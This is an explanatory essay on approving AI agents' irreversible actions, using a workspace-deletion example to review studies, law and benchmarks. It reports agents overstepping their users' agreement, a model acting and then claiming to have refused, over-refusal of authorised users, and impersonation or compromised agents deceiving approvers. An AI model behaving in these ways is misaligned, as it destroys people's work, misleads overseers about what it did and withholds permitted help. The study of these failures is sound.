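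Twelve employees of a large technology company used both the old and new screens to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is two more correct judgments out of 48. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, up from 3.6 with the old one.

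People often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In an earlier experiment with 12 other people, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a summary organised around the task's requirements. The tasks were not evenly matched across the designs, and both experiments were small.

Ana could make the same mistake. If her agent reported that it had found the workspace, checked that nobody was using it and copied her files, each step would sound sensible, but she would not learn that Ben's files had no backup. Participants in the experiment liked seeing what the agent had looked for and failed to find, so a better prompt might include the line "No copy of Ben's 90 files found".

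### What happens after many prompts

The problem is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens for phone apps, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (93% in an earlier figure from Anthropic), but that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a careful person should approve 97 of them.

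In a more informative test, Anthropic planted dangerous commands and reports that testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by following the same 400 people over time. They analyzed 11,429 reviews from 2025 of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. When they divided each person's reviews into ten stages, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first stage to the last.

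Submissions stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may have earned some of the extra approvals by writing better code. Reviewers also took longer to respond, probably because they had more work waiting.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

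Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. That fits the ledger results, since the ledger and the line-by-line changes both give people something concrete to check.

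People outside the software industry also approve things they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day, with nothing of their own at stake. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who were asked about every action approved 40% of these extra actions. Some were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. But 12 approved one that permanently deleted an old work timesheet.

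Another 35 people first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent asked about an extra action, they approved it 67% of the time. They blocked 40% of all the extra actions, compared with 60% in the group without rules. People may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests. Yan recruited part of this group later, so assignment to the two groups was not fully random. Both groups felt about equally in control.

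Approving actions without looking, or without enough information, can cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because users were tired of answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

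These habits also make past approvals a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. A system that learned from Ana's clicks might infer that she doesn't mind deletions, when she was only in a hurry. The study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

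### When to ask

The timing of a question also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when an agent should pause during a long task so that the user spends the least time overall. At each pause, the user confirms that the work so far is right. If it isn't, they find the first wrong step and correct it, and then wait for the agent to redo the work from there. The expected time spent on one stretch of the task is:

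```
time to confirm
  + sum over every step m in the stretch of
      P(first error is at m)
      × (time to find it + time to correct it
         + time to redo the work from m)
```

If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that the first error comes at step *m* of the stretch is *p*^(*m* − 1) × (1 − *p*). The method adds the expected time for the rest of the task and picks the schedule with the lowest total.

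One of the test tasks had 12 steps, and the agent had a 91% chance of getting each one right. That gave it a 69% chance of getting the first four steps right, but only a 32% chance of getting all 12 right. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks after step 4, it has to redo three steps, compared with 11 if the user checks only at the end. But if the mistake comes at step 11, the early check takes time without saving any work.

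Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent. Compared with checking only at the end, it reduced the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of the participants preferred it. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, 2% less when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more when it came late. Each check was also quicker, because people only had to review the latest steps.

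The calculation counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, which is impossible after an irreversible action such as a purge. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work.

Their method also assumes that people always notice an error when they check. If someone mistakenly approves step 4, the method would treat the first four steps as correct and look for errors only in later ones. The assumption is optimistic, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers missed between a quarter and half of the unsafe requests.

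Early checks can therefore help catch misunderstandings, but they can't replace a final check before a permanent action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human review is not a meaningful control if the reviewer has the wrong evidence or sees it only after the important change. Ana's agent could show her the list of files before it starts copying them, then ask again just before the purge.

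### Whether a second approver helps

Another way to catch mistakes is to require two people to approve. Suppose both see the plain prompt and make mistakes independently at the rates in Hossain and colleagues' study. Both would approve an unsafe request about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), compared with 55% for one person. Both would approve a legitimate request about 84% of the time (0.917 × 0.917), so the share of legitimate requests that fail would rise from about 8% to 16%.

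The same calculation works for the ledger and for a quorum of two out of three:

| Who must approve | Plain prompt: unsafe approved | Plain prompt: legitimate approved | Ledger: unsafe approved | Ledger: legitimate approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 55% | 92% | 24% | 86% |
| Both of two people | 30% | 84% | 6% | 74% |
| Any two of three people | 57% | 98% | 15% | 95% |

With plain prompts, the quorum approves slightly more unsafe requests than one person does, because each member is more likely than not to approve an unsafe request. With the ledger, the quorum does better than one person on both unsafe and legitimate requests. A company should therefore improve the evidence before it adds approvers. One review with the ledger takes about as much of people's time as two plain-prompt reviews, which take about 33 seconds together, but it lets through fewer unsafe requests and approves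 slightly more legitimate ones.

In practice, two people's mistakes are rarely independent. If both see a prompt that leaves out the raw invoice rows, neither has a good reason to refuse. Suppose each person approves 95% of the unsafe requests that look harmless and 15% of those that look suspicious, and there are equally many of each. One person would approve 55% of the unsafe requests. Two people would both approve 46%, even without talking to each other, while independent mistakes would give 30%. An attacker can also use a compromised agent to deceive approvers, who rarely notice, according to research that Hossain and colleagues cite.

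People may also rely on each other. If the second approver copied the first one's decision half the time, the pair would approve about 43% of unsafe requests. Each person might check less carefully because someone else is checking too. If that raised each person's rate of unsafe approvals from 55% to 74%, two approvers would be no better than one checking alone.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people judge the AI agent actions they approve, but hospitals have long required two nurses to check some medicines. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but rarely did them independently. Often one nurse "primed" the other by sharing information that could influence the result. Westbrook and colleagues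 found that errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with a single check. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

Patient Safety Learning's 2020 summary of the study reports that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses chose to double-check without being required to. Nurses who choose to check may do it more carefully, though they may also choose different cases to check.

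Other evidence is mixed. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 29% fewer errors with double-checking than with single-checking (2.12 versus 2.98 per 1,000 medicines), but the researchers doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered in practice. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies, and just one of them linked double-checking to a significant improvement. They also describe nurses leaving responsibility to each other and junior nurses hesitating to question senior ones.

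Ben could be more useful than a second nurse with the same chart, because he knows whether he has copies of his files and whether he still needs them. Ana doesn't know this, so he is less likely to make the same mistake. To benefit from his knowledge, the storage company should ask him separately, show him which of his files would disappear, and avoid presenting Ana's request as already settled. Otherwise he could be primed to approve it, as the nurses were primed in their checks.

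## Can one person's approval cover other people?

Knowing more about his files than Ana does doesn't by itself mean that Ben has to be asked. Whether one approval is enough depends on what each affected party is entitled to and whether they have let the user decide for them. If Ben had told Ana to do what she liked with the workspace, her approval could cover both of them. Without that permission, her approval would cover only her, however carefully she studied the files.

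### What a yes can give away

Consent permits something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A neighbour who takes Ana's bicycle wrongs her unless she has agreed to lend it. Moral philosophers often describe this as waiving a claim. Ana has a claim that other people leave her bicycle alone, and she temporarily gives up that claim when she lends the bicycle to her neighbour. She can't lend out Ben's bicycle in the same way, because that claim is his.

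The same reasoning applies to the workspace:

1. Ben has a claim that nobody destroys the only copies of his work.
2. Only Ben can waive that claim, unless he has given someone else the power to do so.
3. He hasn't given Ana that power.
4. Ana's approval therefore leaves his claim in place.

The second step has exceptions, such as parents deciding for young children, but none applies to an adult Ana could email.

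This argument protects fewer people than Farzulla's principle, which starts from everyone a decision affects. Suppose a local history society's website links to a public map in the workspace. Closing the workspace would break the link and leave the society worse off. But Ana and Ben never promised to keep the map online, so the society probably has no claim for anyone to waive. Warning the society would be considerate, but Ana doesn't need its agreement.

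Even so, a deletion without Ben's consent is not always wrong. If the workspace were leaking Carla's records, Ana could justify closing it at once. Her justification would be the leak rather than Ben's consent, and she would still owe him an explanation and probably some help recovering his work.

People who think Ana's yes is enough will mostly dispute steps 1 and 3. They might argue that the storage company's terms never gave Ben a claim to have his files kept, or that he implicitly gave Ana the power to decide. Courts have tests for both, although the law can hold people to decisions they never knowingly made.

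### How an assistant comes to involve other people

Most assistants take their instructions, data and permissions from one user, but their work regularly involves other people. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this problem, 38 of them from 2026. It records 118 cases in which another person's involvement created a risk, and identifies five pathways to those risks.

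| Pathway | Example from the studies | Equivalent for the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Several people use one assistant | People share a subscription and can see each other's history | Ana and Ben give the same assistant conflicting instructions |
| One user's assistant deals with other people or their agents | An assistant negotiates on its user's behalf | Ana's agent emails Ben about his files |
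| Separate users depend on the same infrastructure | Two users' sessions share a data store that doesn't tell them apart | The server confuses two customers' approvals |
| The user's data contains information about others | An agent infers sensitive facts about people from its user's messages | Ana's agent reads Carla's records |
| Sensors pick up people nearby | A note-taking assistant records everyone in a meeting | Ana's agent transcribes a visitor talking in the background |

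The resulting risks include mistaking one speaker for another, interrupting, leaking information, coordinating group plans badly, and causing friction between people who share an assistant. Problems with authority are the most relevant to irreversible actions. In the studies, agents followed a less senior person's instruction over a more senior one's and accepted superficial signs of identity as proof that someone was their owner. In one case, an invalid approval still led to a booking.

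Researchers had built or tested a response in only 32 of the 118 cases and proposed one in another 70, while 16 had none. For authority problems, they had tested measures such as tying each instruction to a person's role and permissions, and requiring extra approval for serious actions. But the reviewers found no demonstration that these controls reliably stop an invalid approval from reaching the final action.

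Tools for obtaining consent from affected people are even less developed, and the existing ones mostly limit what cameras and microphones capture. One system for shared virtual-reality sessions crops images to protect privacy and asks for confirmation before uploading them, but it asks only the user.

These numbers describe what researchers have studied and don't measure how often the problems occur. Little of the research covers people like Carla. The reviewers coded 123 roles for the additional people, and only eight belonged to someone whose information appeared in another person's data.

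### Co-owners

Agency law deals with one person acting for another. Lawyers call the person who acts an "agent", but "representative" is a clearer word for Ana's possible role because it avoids confusion with the AI agent. American law recognises two main kinds of authority that she might have.

Actual and apparent authority both have to come from Ben's words or conduct. Ana has actual authority when these lead her to reasonably believe that he wants her to do something for him. She has apparent authority when they lead someone else, such as the storage company, to reasonably believe that she may act for him.

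| What happened | Does Ana have actual authority? | Can the storage company rely on her? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben wrote to Ana, "Close it whenever you like" | Yes | Yes |
| Ben told the company that Ana manages the account, then privately told her to keep his files | No | Probably, unless it knew about his second message |
| Ana told the company that Ben had agreed, but he hadn't | No | No, unless Ben did something to make her claim believable |
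| Ben didn't answer Ana's email | Usually not | Usually not |

The law and the moral argument lead to different conclusions in the second row. Apparent authority protects the company because it had good reason to trust what Ben told it, even though he never consented to the purge. Ben might be unable to blame the company, but he could still hold Ana responsible for ignoring his message.

An AI agent adds nothing to Ana's authority. If the agent tells the company that "both owners have agreed", the company should give that no more weight than if Ana had typed it herself. Ben could also approve the closure afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. His approval may settle who is responsible for the closure, but it doesn't restore the deleted files.

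Some relationships give one person the authority to act for others. If Ana and Ben ran the project as a business partnership, the partnership law of most US states would let either of them act for the business in its ordinary course. Anything else would need both to agree. Deleting duplicate invoices would surely be ordinary. Deleting a whole project might be too, if the partnership had always deleted its files after five years, but that would be hard to defend if the partnership had never done it before.

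Co-ownership doesn't have one standard meaning. If Ana and Ben wrote a report together, US copyright law would let either of them license it non-exclusively without asking the other, as long as they shared the profits. UK law would require them both to agree. Neither rule was designed for deleting the last copy, so the storage company shouldn't infer from the word "owner" that Ana may decide for Ben. Somebody has to work out whose approval is needed before writing the list of required signers.

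### Counterparties and platforms

When an agent buys from a seller, the seller consents by agreeing to the sale, but it is harder to tell whether the agent has committed its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

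A buyer therefore can't escape a purchase merely because nobody showed her a prompt. But prompts do have a legal role under section 10, which West Virginia, for example, has enacted as West Virginia Code's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*. Suppose a man is selling a desk to Ana's shopping agent and types $20 instead of $200. The agent accepts immediately, without giving him a chance to check. He can undo the sale if he:

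- promptly tells Ana about the mistake and that he didn't mean to agree to that price
- takes reasonable steps to return the $20
- hasn't benefited from the money.

If Ana's agent had first shown him a confirmation screen, he would lose this protection, though the general law of mistake might still help him. The rule gives whoever runs the software a reason to let other people correct their errors, and the parties can't remove the rule by contract.

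The protection doesn't cover errors by a person's own agent. If Ana's agent orders ten desks instead of one, she hasn't made a slip while dealing with somebody else's software, so she would have to rely on other law. UETA attributes an electronic agent's actions to the person who uses it, so if Ana's agent accepts the storage company's closure terms, Ana has accepted them, and undoing the contract wouldn't bring back the files. Whether she also accepted them for Ben still depends on her authority, which UETA doesn't supply.

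A platform can also object to the agent itself, even when it would accept the same request from the user directly. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop.

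In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge expected Amazon to win because Amazon hadn't authorized Perplexity's access, even if Amazon's customers had. On that view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August.

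The appeals court decided only who was accessing Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. It didn't hold that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the customers were accessing Amazon through their own computers, and that Perplexity wasn't accessing it. A court might decide differently about an agent that runs on its maker's servers.

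The judges also left open other kinds of claim, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against its customers. If it could, a user who lets her agent shop would be taking a risk she probably hasn't considered.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling concerned only the temporary ban, so the lawsuit continued. By 21 September, Amazon had amended its complaint, accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and blocked Meta's Muse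 agent from its store (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

In the workspace example, Ana can't consent for the storage company. If the company's terms forbid agents, her approval doesn't change them or get her agent past a technical block. If the company allows agents, perhaps through terms that software can read, it has agreed to receive their requests but can still refuse a particular one.

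A bill in Congress would take some of that choice away from large platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (AI AGENT Act, S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. Its official purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that users could appoint a registered agent to act on a covered platform "on the same terms as a user". Platforms could still impose security conditions and block malicious agents. The June discussion draft covered platforms with at least 50 million US customers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*.

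The bill would also make agents follow their users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keep records that others can audit. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes this as acting in a "fiduciary-like manner", which means putting the user's interests first. Ben isn't the user, so the duty to avoid foreseeable harm would help him only if regulators or courts read it to include harm to anyone besides the user.

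As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the bill doesn't specify when an agent legally binds its user or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. It was before the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027. Even if it became law and covered the storage company, it would let Ana's agent do anything on the company's service that Ana could do, and Ben would be no better protected.

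### People whose data the agent uses

Carla has no contract with the storage company, but she may have legal rights over the records about her. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she is the data subject, the person the data describes. Ana and Ben are probably the controllers, who decide how and why to use her data, and the storage company follows their instructions. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but Ana and Ben kept Carla's records for work.

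When the GDPR requires consent, it means the data subject's consent, so Ana can't give it for Carla by clicking a button. But Ana may not need it, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Others include carrying out a contract and meeting a legal duty. Controllers also generally mustn't keep personal data longer than they need it, so Ana and Ben may be free to delete Carla's records without asking her, and the law may even require them to.

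The GDPR protects Carla mainly by letting her make requests. She can ask Ana and Ben to erase her records, with some exceptions. If she needs the records for a legal claim, she can instead require them to keep the data but otherwise stop using it, even if they no longer need it. Either request must arrive before the purge to have any effect. Ana and Ben should have told Carla at the start how long they would keep her records, or how they would decide, and that notice may be her only warning of the purge.

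So the storage company or Ana's agent should check whether the retention period has ended and whether Carla has made a request. If the period is over and she hasn't, Ana and Ben can probably delete the records lawfully without her approval. If she has asked them to keep the records for a lawsuit, they can't overrule her just because they both want to close the workspace.

Reading data raises the same problem as deleting it. When Ana connects her mailbox to an agent, she also gives it access to messages that other people wrote. The scoping review describes agents that combine details from messages, calendars and documents to infer sensitive facts about people the user knows. Ana may be entitled to read each message, but her friends didn't agree to have software build profiles of them.

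Sometimes the law requires more approvers without involving the affected person. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd with a list. The organisation using the system must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027.

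The two reviewers check for false matches. Neither represents the person the system identified, and asking that person for consent would often defeat the purpose. The rule wouldn't apply to Ana's workspace, but it is a useful model for cases where the main danger is a factual mistake. It is much less useful for Ben's files, because two careful strangers could confirm that the files are his but would have no right to give them up.

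### When asking everyone isn't practical

Suppose Ana's agent sends 40 emails a day, and each mentions three other people. Asking all of them would produce 120 requests a day. If each took 30 seconds to answer, they would take up an hour of other people's time every day. If everyone had an agent like hers, Ana would also receive about 120 requests a day, and would soon stop reading them. Asking can also invade people's privacy. To get consent from the stranger in the background of a photograph, Ana would first have to find out who he is.

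Under the claims argument, most of these requests are unnecessary, because mentioning a colleague in an ordinary email doesn't usually infringe any claim of theirs. The same is true of many bystanders, like the history society with its broken link. When an action would seriously wrong a bystander, asking for consent is usually the wrong remedy too. In one study from the scoping review, someone impersonated an agent's owner and got the agent to broadcast false accusations about another person. The agent should have refused, because even the real owner's approval wouldn't have made that acceptable.

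Implied consent could make more requests unnecessary. A patient who holds out an arm for an injection has agreed without saying so, because everyone involved understands the gesture. Ben might similarly have agreed to Ana's decision by joining a workspace that either owner can close, depending on what he knew. If the company told him plainly, "Either owner can permanently delete everything without asking the other", and he accepted, then he gave Ana the power that step 3 of the argument denies her. Her approval would then cover his files, but not Carla's records.

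It would be much less convincing if the rule appeared only on page 14 of the terms. Similarly, according to UETA's official comments, a carmaker can't rely on the Act to treat a recall posted on its website as notice to a buyer who has never logged on, even if the purchase contract said that notices would arrive that way. A closure warning inside an app that Ben hasn't opened for a year has the same weakness.

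Ana may also feel sure that Ben wouldn't mind, but she is predicting his consent and could be wrong. A prediction is good enough for moving his duplicate files to a 30-day bin if she tells him, because he can restore them, but not for permanently deleting them.

The remaining alternative is to act first and pay afterwards. Lawyers distinguish between rules that require the owner's agreement before anyone takes or damages something and rules that allow it but require compensation. Compensation has an advantage over a veto because Ben would receive what his loss was worth but couldn't keep Ana from closing the workspace on time.

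How well this works depends on what the purge destroys. If Ben could recreate 60 of his 90 files in 20 hours, $1,000 would cover his time at $50 an hour. But if the other 30 files are recordings of someone who has since died, no payment would replace them, and Ben would never have agreed to the price, whatever it was.

To get compensation, Ben would also have to discover the loss and prove it, which is difficult when the purge has deleted the evidence. The storage company would at least have to keep a list of what it deleted and tell him. He would then need to know whom to claim from. The scoping review found that when an action combines several people's messages, stored memories and tool calls, those affected may struggle to work out which of these caused the outcome. Carla could claim compensation under the GDPR if an unlawful deletion harmed her, but the money wouldn't restore the evidence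 for her lawsuit.

For files that Ben can replace, then, a promise of compensation may be a fair substitute for asking him first. For files he can't replace, Ana could instead pay to prevent the loss. If storing his 30 recordings costs $2 a month, she could pay $24 to keep them for a year while the company tries to reach him, and close the rest of the workspace today.

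## Can software recognise an irreversible action and the people it affects?

Before anyone can ask Ben about his recordings or pay to keep them, software has to detect that the purge is permanent and that Ben has files in the workspace. Ana's tool call contains only the names of a tool and a workspace, so neither fact appears in it.

### Why the command isn't enough

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who turned off approvals for individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down. During routine debugging, two of their agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on the company's live systems. The deletions did no harm because the tables were temporary, and the developers had just made them and planned to rebuild them. But nothing in the system distinguished those tables from critical ones, so the same command would also have deleted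 a table of customer orders.

A command can also hide what it does, as in the `setup.py` example, and *Shall We Approve?* (2026) warns that build files and compiled programs can do the same.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They call an action restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- someone has a complete record of the earlier state
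- whoever acted can restore that state without another person's help
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

They labeled 536 tools and compared the labels with the Model Context Protocol's yes-or-no hints. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the labels and hints put 118 in different classes. For 20 tools, following the hints would have let an agent skip an approval that the labels required, and for 41 it would have added an approval that they didn't. But the labels aren't a reliable standard. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe.

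Some of this uncertainty comes from the tools. For example, closing a browser tab can destroy unsaved text. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

Undoing an action can also harm somebody else. In another test, an agent changed a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy from before the agent's change erased the colleague's work every time. Similarly, the storage company could erase everything Ben had added in the past week if it restored the workspace from last week's copy.

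Effects also build up over several steps, as in the invoice case, where a harmless-looking attachment contained forbidden data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under two rules. The simpler rule separated calls that read from calls that write. The stricter rule also tracked whether the agent had read any data and, if so, paused it before it could send anything to an unapproved destination. In 29 attacks with an identifiable harmful call, the simpler rule would have paused 18 and the stricter rule all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule raised the number of prompts only from 1,895 to 1,904. But it would have caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

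### Do models notice when to stop?

A model could judge each case from its context, but current evidence suggests that it would often judge badly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single changed detail means that it should refuse or ask first. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a temporary folder, but the files in it are tagged "do not delete". A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

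The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On high-stakes requests, such as posting the user's salary details to a company channel, the models scored between 6.7% and 53.3%. They held back about as often when a task would change something (58.5%) as when it only required a report (61.8%).

Seven models pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after they had cancelled the flight. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refused. More information wouldn't prevent all of these failures, because when the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it.

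Newer models have similar trouble in an artificial game from *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), which tests whether agents notice that a step closes off an option. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record makes the change it needs impossible. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two other models read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of games, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did.

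A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes by the newer models. Repeating it on every record prevented most of them. The game is very different from office work, but the results suggest that a warning works better beside the thing at risk than in general instructions. The storage company could include such a warning in the result Ana's agent gets when it looks up the workspace.

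The product around the model also affects how often an agent oversteps what the user agreed to. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. In a set of paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had agreed to, but overstepped in 17.1% of tests without that text. Across the full study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product ran it. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

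Many other tests don't measure this. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), several well-known benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, without checking whether the agent kept a way to reverse it.

### One agent with several users

An agent can recognise a deletion without identifying whose wishes count. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that developers mostly train models to serve one user. When several people share an agent, the software usually combines their messages under a single "user" role, with a name attached to each message.

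Yang and colleagues treat each person as a separate principal with a level of authority, private information and goals. The agent should choose the action *a* that gives the highest total:

```
w1 × U1(a) + w2 × U2(a) + ... + wN × UN(a)

where a must be an action that the policy allows
```

Here *U* measures how well the action serves each person, and *w* is that person's weight. Suppose closing the workspace is worth 2 to Ana and −5 to Ben. With equal weights of 1, the total is −3, so the agent should leave it open. If Ana's weight were 3, the total would be +1 and the agent should close it. But if the policy forbids deleting Ben's files without his agreement, the agent can't close the workspace without it, whatever the weights are. The sum leaves out Carla because she doesn't use the agent.

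The researchers tested 26 models on three kinds of task with simulated users:

1. **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive halts a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The model must choose which requests to accept and then carry them out.
2. **Access control.** The model guards something like a salary database. It must help the authorised people and refuse the others, some of whom lie about their permissions or apply pressure.
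3. **Coordination.** The model must find a meeting time that suits everyone who has to attend, and ask for any missing availability.

The table shows four of the strongest models. The score in the first column penalises a model both for accepting requests it should refuse and for refusing requests it should accept.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
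|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost no secrets, partly because it refused requests from people who had a right to the information. Its accuracy in following instructions fell from 94.2% when users' requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so passing a single check doesn't show that a model will keep protecting private information as a conversation continues.

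Scheduling was hard mainly because the model had to keep track of several people. When Yang and colleagues replaced the participants with one organiser who could see everyone's calendar, the four models they retested succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often. An agent that had to collect answers from Ana, Ben and Carla separately could have the same difficulty.

The instruction test also resolves conflicts by rank, which wouldn't work for the workspace because Ana's manager may outrank Ben but doesn't own his files. Yang and colleagues warn against copying their hierarchy into real products and say that authority should come from ownership, delegation and consent.

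### Moving the rules outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, tried to improve these results without changing the model. Their system surrounds it with four components:

1. A gatekeeper looks up what each user may see. It is ordinary code and doesn't rely on what anyone claims in the conversation.
2. A mediator, which uses a language model, plans how to respond to each user.
3. Separate workers write the replies, each seeing only one user's conversation.
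4. A compliance checker, also ordinary code, blocks any reply that contains a protected word or number that the recipient may not see. In the instruction test, it sends back replies that break a stated requirement.

They compared this system with a single model on two of Yang and colleagues' three tests:

| Model | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Accuracy on conflicting instructions |
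|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6% → 100% | 59.7% → 98.9% | 87.0% → 97.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 100% → 100% | 71.5% → 99.2% | 85.1% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% → 100% | 69.7% → 99.1% | 58.1% → 92.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5% → 100% | 25.7% → 58.9% | 30.9% → 78.1% |

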